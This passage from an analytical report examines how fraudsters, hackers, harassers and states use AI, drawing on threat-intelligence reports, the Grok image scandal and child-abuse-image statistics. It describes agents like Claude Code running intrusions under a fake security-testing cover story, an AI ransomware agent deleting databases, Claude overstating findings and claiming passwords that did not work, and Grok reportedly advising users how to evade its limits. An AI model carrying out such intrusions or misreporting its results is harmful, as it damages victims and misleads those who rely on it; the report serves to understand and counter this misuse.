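Saturation would limit these gains. Luu and Samuel suggest that public awareness may explain why reports of malicious addresses levelled off, but that change wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence. Fraudsters' own behaviour is better evidence that suspicion hurts them. The dating-app studio tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot, and paid real people partly to reassure them. OpenAI saw scammers tell ChatGPT to remove em-dashes from its writing, probably because readers had come to see them as a sign of AI.

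Potential victims have the same tools. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message gets a second opinion when it can do the most to stop the scam.

Defenders can also waste a scammer's time, as Herley pointed out. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025) describes an AI system built to study scammers' methods by posing as a victim and keeping them talking. In the invented example above, 300 of these decoys would wipe out the human scammer's $15,000 profit, but wiping out the profit of the scammer who uses AI to chat and sends the plausible email would take 58,000. Decoys would therefore do the most damage to gangs that still rely on human labour, or to automated ones whose AI can't tell a decoy from a victim before passing it to a closer.

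None of this shows that returns have fallen. Reported losses were still rising quickly in 2025. Each fraudster could be earning less if there are more fraudsters, but nobody outside the gangs has figures for what a thousand messages bring in now compared with 2022.

### Gangs and lone fraudsters

If skill, money and access decide who gains, organised groups should gain more from AI than people working alone. The most ambitious cases support this. The dating-app studio needed programmers, models from several AI companies, accounts from resellers to get around Anthropic's restrictions, and people to make video calls. A lone fraudster with a chatbot subscription could not easily assemble all that.

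Lone fraudsters can rent some of this automation. Anthropic compares the dating apps with a 2025 case in which someone ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. But conversation is only one part of a fraud, and few offenders seem to know every part. Of the 50,761 accounts that Sundriyal and colleagues found in the fraud communities on Dread, 71.6% posted about only one of the six stages of fraud. The 8.8% that posted about three or more wrote nearly half of the content.

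Lone fraudsters may gain proportionally more than scam compounds, though. With AI, someone who speaks only one language and can hold five conversations at a time can reach thousands of possible victims instead of a handful. A compound already has hundreds of workers, many of them unpaid, so AI mostly saves its managers wages that were already low. OpenAI has banned both lone scammers and large centres, and found that they mostly used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as translation. That help is more useful to someone who can't give those tasks to a colleague.

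The rival explanation therefore seems right about who builds the most elaborate systems, and probably about who makes the most money with them. It doesn't explain why rich gangs that employed AI specialists kept using people for work a model could do. Managers did so because people cost less, but that can change quickly as models get cheaper and police raids make a building full of captives more expensive to run. If AI becomes the cheaper option, advertisements for chatters in places like Poipet should decline while fraud losses keep rising.

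## Are criminals who break into computer systems handing the work to AI?

Scam compounds could put off automation because they had captive workers to type the messages. But criminals who break into companies' computers need people who can find their way around an unfamiliar network, and few people can. These criminals mostly make money through ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, or by stealing data and threatening to publish it. Both take many hours of searching and trial and error, so an AI agent that does skilled work cheaply should appeal to them.

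### From writing tools to running break-ins

Two of the criminals described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) used Claude to write malicious software. One was a Russian-speaking developer who already understood Windows well. The other was a UK-based seller of ransomware kits, sold for $400 to $1,200, who apparently could not have written the encryption without help. Both used Claude only to produce the software, and someone still had to break into systems and use it.

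In a third case, a criminal used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, to help carry out break-ins. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped during live intrusions and sorted the stolen data. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

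The criminal set the aim of the campaign and gave Claude a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Within those limits, Claude decided how to get further into a network and which data to take. Anthropic concluded that one person with an agent could have the impact of a criminal team, but it doesn't report how many victims paid. Someone who can write down preferred methods also probably already knows something about hacking.

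By 2026, some criminals had AI agents running several stages of an attack with little supervision. In a September report, Anthropic describes a loose set of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding payment to keep it private. In one operation, they broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another operation, they went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

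A Russian-speaking criminal in the same report had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, and had sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, repeating a method that had worked once. AI agents searched for ways in, retested what they found and wrote up the results. The criminal wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

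### How much uplift?

Anthropic measures uplift by speed, scale and depth. Speed has the best evidence, since several break-ins took only hours. The evidence for scale is the number of victims, which can mislead. One break-in at a shared supplier exposed all 200 customers, and it would have done so whether or not the thieves used AI. The thirty AI companies are better evidence of scale, because the attacker had to approach each one separately.

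Depth means how far an attacker gets into a victim's systems and how much they can do there. Anthropic reports that operators often didn't understand the networks they had entered and left it to Claude to find the valuable data. This seems to have increased the depth reached by people who would otherwise have got lost or given up.

These figures cover only attacks that used AI, though, so they don't measure uplift, which is the difference AI made. For comparison, Anthropic offers only its own judgement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. ShinyHunters had already carried out several large thefts, so its affiliates might have succeeded without Claude, but more slowly.

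How autonomously the AI works also doesn't determine how much damage an attack does. In several of the most serious break-ins in the September report, a person directed every step. Anthropic argues that agents mainly lower the attacker's costs without changing the possible payoff much, so victims who were once too small become worth attacking.

As an invented example of how large this effect could be, suppose a break-in takes 40 hours, including four to review the stolen data and negotiate. The criminal's time is worth $50 an hour, and one victim in 50 pays. The criminal then spends $2,000 on each victim, or $100,000 for each payment, so only victims who can pay more than that are worth attacking. If an agent does 36 of the hours for a total of $50 and the criminal does the other four, each victim costs $250 and the threshold falls to $12,500. A small business could then be worth attacking.

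If the agent also did the last four hours at no extra cost, the threshold would fall to $2,500. That gives criminals a reason to hand over the negotiating too, and some forum members had already discussed this in 2025. Yet in the September cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Like the managers of scam compounds, they may not trust an agent with the step that brings in the money.

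### How independent was the ransomware agent?

The strongest claim of a fully automated crime came in July 2026, when *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described what the security company Sysdig believes is the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. The agent entered an internet-facing server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and moved to a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, left a ransom note and deleted whole databases.

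Clark gives four reasons for thinking that a model was in charge:

1. The attack code contained running commentary on why each step mattered, which people rarely write in code they will use once.
2. The attacker corrected its mistakes very quickly. After one failed login, it found the likely cause and sent a working fix within 31 seconds.
3. It acted on ordinary written text planted on the target, which a simple scanning program would not have understood.
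4. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, which a model could have picked up in training.

The first three are good evidence that a model wrote the commands and adapted them as it went, especially since Sysdig recorded more than 600 purposeful pieces of attack code in a short period. The Bitcoin address is much weaker evidence because it belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may have supplied it. Clark says Sysdig can't tell whether that is what happened.

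It is less clear how much a person decided. Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions and doesn't know where the agent got the password for the database server, which was the real target. A person may have stolen or bought that password and pointed the agent at the server. If so, the agent carried out the attack by itself, but only after a human had chosen the victim and obtained the password, one of the harder steps. This would fit Anthropic's cases, where people also chose the targets.

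The attack looks like a badly botched way to make money. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. If the model did make up the payment address from memory, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The agent wrote in its code that it had copied the data to another server before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of that.

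An experienced extortionist would care about these errors, because victims have less reason to pay a criminal known for not returning data. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) reports that the security company NCC Group highlighted the case in its July threat report, when ransomware was already increasing. This attack probably earned nothing, and a single attack can't account for much of that increase.

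### The rise in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", packages that let AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Security professionals built such packages to test their clients' defences. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with cheap, capable open models or access to commercial models through illegal resellers.

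On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of a broader shift to "largely automated" attacks. ("Super Intelligence" is the current US administration's name for AI.) The campaigns it described had been running since at least October and had hit organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI did not say how many incidents there had been. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

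Much of the official concern is about ARTEX, an open-source framework. According to the news site ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), criminals and others were misusing it within weeks of its release in July. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, about 90% of which first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count is a better measure of interest in the tool than of crime.

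The NCSC's statements seem to differ on when attacks increased. On 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents might be coming, but Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) notes that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the flood of newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Victims often report late, which may explain part of the difference. The two statements may also refer to different things, since the agents were using familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys, rather than the newly discovered flaws.

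Better detection may also explain some of the rise. The NCSC says the frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, and an agency that has just learned to recognise a tool will find more cases of its use. But reports from several sectors in Britain and the United States over the same few months make a real increase likely.

### Why the forums looked so quiet

Hughes and colleagues, whose data ended on 10 July 2026, found that AI had changed the business of cybercrime very little. The later rise doesn't contradict their finding, partly because ARTEX came out that same month and the NCSC's increase began in September. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), published on 22 September, still reported no rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches.

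Dates can't be the whole explanation, because the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and the other criminals in Anthropic's September report were active between December 2025 and August 2026, mostly while Hughes and colleagues were still collecting data. These criminals probably belonged to the more private groups that don't show up on open forums.

Cheaper models then probably made the same methods available to more people. Until mid-2026, a criminal who wanted a capable agent usually had to get past a company's safeguards or steal someone else's access, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did when they used their victims' AI accounts to run attacks. An open-weight model and a free framework make most of that work unnecessary.

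The NCSC also says the tools give a typical attacker no capability they couldn't already get. If so, attackers are committing familiar crimes faster and more cheaply. Hughes and colleagues expected roughly this, although they didn't expect agents to spread so quickly.

### Profit or skill?

The intruders who sought money used agents much as the theory of instrumental offending would predict. They attacked whoever was exposed, repeated whatever worked and switched to a new type of victim when it looked more valuable. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies they had also broken into and extorted. None of these intruders seems to have minded handing the skilled work to AI.

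But profit doesn't explain who adopted agents. Anthropic's September report also describes a state espionage group and a politically motivated hacker who used similar methods. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals, which would give every kind of intruder a reason to use it. The FBI's December notice names no group or motive, and the bureau had earlier warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using ARTEX, so an unknown part of the rise had nothing to do with money.

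In the cases known up to the summer of 2026, skill and access explain who adopted AI automation better than motive does. Most of the adopters had broken into systems before, could set up groups of agents and keep them running, and had a supply of stolen AI credentials. Anthropic's sorting of banned accounts by orchestration, the ability to direct AI through a whole attack, also supports this explanation. All 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity fitted a standard public catalogue of attack methods, but the catalogue had no entry for orchestration.

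Both bodies of evidence leave people out. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the most skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Skilled hackers who have no interest in money and decided against using agents are also missing. Without those people, nobody can say whether profit-seekers adopted agents sooner than equally skilled hackers who weren't after money.

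### What newcomers can do

The two accounts differ most in their predictions about people with little skill. If profit drives adoption, we should expect unskilled people who want money to start breaking into systems as soon as agents make it cheap, and to target small victims that professionals ignore. If success depends on skill, newcomers will try the same tools but get stuck, and experienced criminals will take most of the gains.

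The British ransomware seller is the clearest example of a newcomer who benefited from AI. This person apparently couldn't write or fix the software without Claude, yet it worked and was on sale from January 2025, though Anthropic gives no sales figures. But selling ransomware is easier than using it, because the seller doesn't have to break into a company or persuade anyone to pay a ransom.

Clark argues from the Sysdig case that anyone who can afford to run an agent can now run ransomware. The case doesn't show this, because nobody knows who the operator was. Losing the encryption key looks like a beginner's mistake, but an expert who left an agent unsupervised could have made it too. If the operator was a beginner, the agent got them into the victim's database but left them without a way to be paid.

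The skill required also depends on the task. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has warned that AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" make it more likely that attackers will find and exploit flaws on a large scale, according to The Record. Finding new flaws still seems to take expertise. Looking for forgotten passwords and old, unrepaired flaws takes patient, repetitive searching, which a free framework can do automatically. The framework also gives beginners some of its author's skill, as ready-made scripts on forums did for an earlier generation.

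Newcomers probably began to matter only in the autumn of 2026, when frameworks and cheap models were both easy to get. If they did, and they mostly wanted money, investigators should find more small organisations among the victims, more clumsy ransom demands, and more attacks that do damage but earn nothing.

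## Do harassers and sexual abusers automate?

A criminal who breaks into companies for money can always attack another company, but a harasser usually has a single victim. Harassment still takes effort, however. In May 2023, the researcher Sameer Hinduja argued in an article for the Cyberbullying Research Center that time, creativity and effort had limited how much abuse one person could send, and that generative AI could automate the whole process. AI could also search a victim's posts and photographs in minutes, where a stalker might need weeks, and then write threats that mentioned recent events in the victim's life. Hinduja thought it was only a matter of time before conversational agents became a main means of harassment.

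This forecast treats effort only as a burden. The prediction that harassers will use AI for skills they lack but do the tormenting themselves assumes that some of them find part of the effort rewarding. The evidence differs considerably among three uses of AI: making sexual or humiliating images of someone, sending abuse in volume, and automating ongoing contact with a victim.

### A dollar a picture

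People were selling fake nude images well before the large AI companies had image tools that could make them easily. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum advertisement from the second quarter of 2023 in which a seller, who claimed to have three partners, offered to make any girl nude. One picture cost $1, ten cost $8, fifty cost $40 and ninety cost $75. Ninety pictures would have cost $72 in smaller packs, which suggests that the seller had probably not planned the pricing carefully.

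Hughes and colleagues take such services as a sign that safeguards were working to some extent, since nobody would pay for a picture that any chatbot would make for free. They suggest tracking the prices over time to see how well safeguards hold up. But prices also depend on competition among sellers and demand for the pictures, so a falling price wouldn't necessarily mean that safeguards had failed.

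Someone who buys such a picture for a dollar also has to find the forum, trust a stranger who may be a thief, and hand over a photograph of the victim. In late 2025, a mainstream product removed all of these obstacles.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence. On Musk's social media platform, X, users can ask Grok's account questions or tell it to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the company made image generation and editing available to all users in December 2025.

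Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

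The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit organisation, each estimated how many of the images were sexual:

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, chosen at random |
| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
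| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

CCDH and the newspaper both used AI to classify the images, and the newspaper's reporters checked a selection by hand. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it covers more people and two more days. CCDH also counted any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear, which must include some that nobody would object to. It didn't look at the original photographs or users' prompts, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so it couldn't tell who had consented.

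CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, chance alone could put the total anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In lawsuits filed in November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon described millions of victims, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The estimates don't establish that there were millions of victims, because they count images and one woman may appear in hundreds. They are still very large compared with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

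X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, it said nobody could use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Nearly 30% of the images of children that CCDH had found were still on X a week or more after somebody flagged them.

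By the time the estimates came out on 22 January, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations. California's attorney general announced another that month. The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to look for and reduce risks in their own services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and that in one of them X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. The Commission had not finished its investigation by early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

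Virginia and Oregon allege that Grok can still make such images and advises users how to get around its limits. The company says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk at first laughed at the pictures and praised the growth in users.

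### What the surge says about motive

The fourteenfold rise in nine days probably came from greater opportunity, as Felson and Clarke would have expected, rather than a sudden growth in the wish to see women undressed. The free editor also let people who had wanted such pictures make them without the skill they had lacked. The fall on 8 January supports this explanation, since a subscription fee put off a good many users. The fee also attached a payment, and often a name, to each request, which may have mattered more than the money.

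Motive helps explain what people asked for. Everyone had the same picture editor, and between two-fifths and two-thirds of its output was sexual, mostly pictures of women. But we can't tell from this what each user wanted. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, whom users may have digitally undressed for sexual pleasure. Others were apparently ordinary users of X. Posting such a picture where the woman and her followers will see it looks more like humiliation, and one woman replied to hers by demanding that the account delete it. Some users may have joined in because everybody else was, and would never have looked for a nudify app.

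These users chose the woman and wrote the request, but they did not have to make the picture. They also handed over its publication, perhaps without thinking about it. A buyer on a forum gets a file and must decide whether to send it to anyone, whereas Grok's account published the picture itself. Publication is a large part of the harm, so Grok did more than supply the skill to make the picture, although the person who requested it still witnessed the humiliation.

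Specialists in online abuse had expected AI to bring in newcomers. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts in Trust and Safety, the field that tries to protect people from harm online. The experts came from companies, charities and universities in 15 countries. Each workshop covered one subject: child safety, hate and harassment, scams, elections or violent extremism.

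The harassment experts said that victims used to be mainly celebrities but now also include teachers, pupils and other people with a photograph online. One recalled that faking a picture once took Photoshop, expertise and time. Participants also raised teenagers' use of nudify apps, which fits the idea that AI brings in new abusers who want to impress or hurt their classmates and could never have made such an image without it. Another expert expected platforms to help famous victims much faster than unknown ones.

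These are the views of professionals who deal with abuse, and they see the cases that are reported. Most of the researchers work for Google, which hosted the workshops, and the study gives no figures for how many harassers use AI. But the experts described this widening range of offenders and victims at least a year before Grok made it publicly visible.

### Sellers, buyers and platforms

A fake nude image often involves people with different motives. The forum seller in 2023 wanted money and presumably didn't care who was in the pictures. The customer may have wanted revenge, sexual gratification or something to show friends. Marchal and colleagues found both profit and harassment among the apparent goals in the press cases they collected. But a single image can serve both, so the goal an observer records depends on whose motive they consider.

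Sellers, like fraudsters, also have reason to automate everything from advertising to delivery, while buyers have very little left to do. If a free tool appears, sellers lose their business but buyers still have their reasons for wanting the pictures, so the harm may grow as the profit disappears. At the 2023 price of a dollar each, three million pictures would have cost $3 million, and probably few of the people who used Grok would have paid.

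Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that a third party also profited. According to the state's complaint, Musk and his colleagues saw a market opportunity in sexual content, removed standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" to attract users to a product that was lagging behind its rivals. The court has yet to test these claims. If Jones is right, a company seeking growth supplied the tool, and users who mostly weren't seeking money used it to do harm. Forecasts that consider only the users' motives would then miss why the tool was so easy to misuse.

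Sextortionists use the same skill for a different purpose. They threaten to release a sexual image unless the victim pays or sends more images. One expert in the workshops described a man who asked for help because someone was extorting him with an AI-made picture of himself. The picture was legal in the country where it was hosted, and the platform removed it only because it broke the platform's rules.

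In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, the service's sextortion reports for 2026 had passed the 2025 total by October, and 95% involved boys. In the AI-made abuse images that the foundation finds, nearly all the children are girls. The figures don't measure how much of the sextortion involves AI, but the difference in victims suggests that largely separate groups commit the two crimes, and that offenders who want money target whoever is most likely to pay.

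### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, has the best running count of those made with AI. Its total for 2025 was 14% higher than the year before (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026), and it counts videos separately (IWF, 2026). Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives figures for still images, and the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives figures for reports.

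| AI-made material found by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | |
| Still images | | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | |
| Reports that contained such material | 193 | 491 | |

The 2024 total is calculated from the 14% rise. The separate counts for 2025 add up to 74 fewer than that year's total, so the categories may differ slightly.

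The most reported comparison is that the IWF found 40% more images in half of 2026 than in all of 2025, or 2.8 times the rate. But still images seem to have fallen by about a third in 2025. There were only 13 videos in 2024, so nearly all of that year's 7,000 or so items must have been still images. Videos then rose to more than 3,000 in 2025. Offenders may have moved to video as the tools improved, or the change may only reflect where the IWF's analysts happened to look. The rise since 2024 is real, but the total for any one year is weak evidence of a trend.

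The counts also can't show how many people are involved, because one person with a model can make thousands of images. Experts convened by Kelley and colleagues described communities rather than isolated individuals, with members trading technical tips and adapting open models together. The offenders seem to share work as hackers do on their forums, and some may value the status they gain by helping. The IWF quotes a forum user who expected that making the material would eventually take no skill.

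A stalker has one victim, but offenders who want sexual images may want new ones indefinitely, so a tool that produces them quickly stays useful. They usually make an image in order to have it. Although their motive is expressive, they have nearly as much reason to automate as a fraudster does.

Greater volume also increases the harm because platforms mainly detect this material by comparing files with a list of known images. That worked tolerably when the same several hundred thousand images kept circulating, but a newly generated image matches nothing on the list. One child-safety expert also described seeing new AI-made pictures of a woman who had been abused as a child years earlier.

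Children made 420 reports of suspected faked images of themselves to Report Remove in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. By the end of June, the IWF had confirmed 268 reports as child sexual abuse material involving suspected fakes. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* points out that these may not all have been made with AI, since older editing software can also fake a picture.

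### Abuse in volume

There is much less evidence that harassers use AI to send abuse in bulk. Hughes and colleagues report "clear signs of automated misogynist harassment" on the forums, but their example is the seller of nude pictures, where AI automated the making of images. The harassment experts worried about volume. One said AI was much cheaper than renting a troll farm, a group of people paid to post abuse or propaganda, and allowed more personal attacks. That describes an organised campaign better than a private grudge, and extremist networks, which have their own reasons to want scale, often run such campaigns.

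A flood of messages can be useful even to a harasser with a single victim. A thousand threats may frighten a woman more than ten, even if she reads only a few. But she can block the sender. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harasser wants to send 200 messages, writes each in three minutes, and can send five from an account before the victim or the platform blocks it. He then needs 40 accounts, each of which takes ten minutes to set up.

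| Task | By hand | With AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 200 messages | 600 minutes | Almost none |
| Setting up 40 accounts | 400 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Total | 1,000 minutes | About 400 minutes |

AI makes the harasser about 2.5 times as fast, and the number of accounts he has then limits him, as it does many fraudsters. A fraud gang can buy accounts with its profits, but the harasser earns nothing from the offence and must pay for them himself. This probably keeps most private harassment smaller than Hinduja expected, unless the harasser is unusually determined or other people join in.

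Hinduja also described report brigading, in which people send a platform many false complaints about someone to get their account closed. A harasser would have good reason to automate this, because the complaints are tedious to write and go to a moderator the harasser will never meet. In 2023 Hinduja had not yet seen a news story about AI being used this way, but thought it reasonable to assume that it would be. If such complaints multiplied while threats sent to victims were still mostly written by people, that would be good evidence that harassers keep doing the part they enjoy.

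### Contact by machine

The prediction would be wrong if many stalkers handed whole conversations with their victims to an agent. A case in Massachusetts comes close. In early 2025, a man agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking after federal prosecutors found that he had set up chatbots to impersonate a university professor. He gave them her personal details, including her home address, and they held sexual conversations with strangers in her name and invited men to her home.

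The chatbots did more than supply a skill the man lacked, because they could keep talking to strangers without him. Stalkers have long placed fake advertisements in a victim's name, but someone then had to answer the replies. Now a chatbot could do that at any hour. The chatbots never talked to the professor, only to strangers. The strangers mattered to the man only as a way of reaching her, so someone fixated on one woman should be most willing to automate that part of the offence. The case is barely consistent with the prediction, and it shows that automation can make stalking far more dangerous even when the stalker has one victim.

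Voice cloning fits better. Hinduja describes harassers who posted AI-made clips of voice actors. In one clip, an actor's cloned voice read out the actor's home address along with racist abuse. The software produced an imitation that few people could have done themselves, while the harassers chose the words and the target.

Cases like these reveal little about how common such behaviour is. The FBI's count of AI-related harassment complaints doesn't distinguish between faked pictures, cloned voices and machine-written messages. A victim who receives a hundred messages from an ex-partner has little reason to wonder whether a machine wrote them, and a partner who controls someone's phone and money may use AI in ways that leave no public trace. A lack of known cases would therefore be poor evidence that stalkers write their own messages.

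Comparing harassers with people who do similar work for money is a little more informative. A harasser who pretends to be someone else faces the same technical problem as the forum members who sold sexual conversations, whose customers had grown suspicious of automation, and can use the same tools. If harassers still write their own messages now that the tools have improved, motive would be a good explanation. Seized phones and chat logs could show whether they still do.

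### Skill, act or both?

AI has clearly given people the skill to make fake sexual images, and this has increased the harm more than any automation of threats or stalking. That half of the prediction holds up well. But opportunity also mattered a good deal, since the number of fake images rose when a popular product made them free and fell when it charged for them. Among people with access to the same tool, motive determined whether they asked for better weather in a holiday photo or a nude image of a classmate.

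The other half of the claim, that harassers will do the tormenting themselves, is plausible but barely tested. Grok's account automated the publishing and the Massachusetts chatbots automated the impersonation, and the offenders didn't seem to miss doing either themselves. Both steps happened at a distance from the victim. Harassers may automate only steps like these, or they may later automate steps closer to the victim.

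The prediction also needs correcting because it grouped sexual abusers with stalkers as people who want the act itself. The number of victims or images an offender wants seems to matter as much as whether money is involved. Someone who collects images can keep using a faster tool long after a man obsessed with one woman has run out of uses for it. The steepest rises so far are in images.

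## What do states use AI for, and must it pay?

A fraudster finds out fairly quickly whether AI helps by seeing whether it brings in more money. Governments often have no such signal. A spy agency may not learn for years whether a stolen document mattered, and a propaganda office can count the articles it publishes much more easily than the people who believe them. This is one reason for the prediction that states will continue ineffective AI operations for longer than criminals will.

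### What a government can want

Some governments want an advantage over their rivals, such as the design of another country's drone. Some want control at home, by learning who might protest and stopping them. Many also want to be able to deny involvement, for example by making foreign propaganda look like local opinion so that nobody can prove who paid for it. These aims can outlast a particular crisis. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), a study of pro-Russian influence campaigns, concludes that Russia's propaganda network has turned from a tool of the war in Ukraine back into a worldwide strategic asset.

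The officials and contractors who do this work for a state have their own goals, which may include a promotion or a renewed contract. Reports, dossiers and view counts help with both, whether or not they achieve anything for the state.

As an invented example, suppose one in 1,000 attempts to steal a missile design succeeds. If the design is worth $50 million to a defence ministry, each attempt is worth $50,000 on average. A criminal who could sell the same file for $20,000 would make an average of $20 per attempt, and wouldn't bother unless an attempt cost less than that. The ministry can afford expensive attempts, but it may run short of people to make them, especially people with the right languages and a security clearance.

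If this is right, we would expect state users to give AI the work that takes up staff time, such as translation, reading, paperwork and software, and to value volume for its own sake. Any large bureaucracy would like these things, so finding them in state operations supports the argument only weakly. The evidence would be stronger if states kept their operations going without results, or used AI for purposes that thieves neglect.

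### How much of the spying did AI do?

In September 2025, Anthropic detected the best-known case of AI espionage, a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 targets around the world, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). The targets included government agencies, large technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and the attackers got into a few of them (Qasim, 2025, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*).

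Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign. *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, an analysis by the technology research firm Forrester, treats that figure as an allegation and argues that the campaign was not quite autonomous or fully agentic, because people still played a part. Forrester accepts that the campaign was a significant step for attackers, but wants Anthropic to describe it using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods.

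The share of the work done by AI is hard to interpret. If AI had replaced 90% of the hours people would have spent, the group could work up to ten times as fast, according to Amdahl's law, or up to five times as fast at 80%. But an agent can send thousands of requests that no human hacker would bother with, which raises its share of the activity without saving anybody time. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so someone had to check.

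Anthropic has since answered some of these doubts. When it sorted its banned accounts, it found that a standard catalogue of attack methods has no entry for orchestration, which is what made the Chinese campaign unusual. Its September 2026 report adds that every class of attacker it investigated now uses orchestration. Neither answer confirms the 80% to 90% figure, which no outsider has been able to check.

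Google saw less automation at first. In February 2026, it reported that government hackers relied on language models for technical research, choosing targets and writing deceptive messages, but had gained no breakthrough capability. It had not seen any state group automate large parts of an attack with Gemini, its own model, which CyberScoop took as a sign that attackers might still be struggling to do so. The attackers may also have been using other companies' models. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a China-linked group that hacked American medical facilities and ran its own model inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI developer would see the requests.

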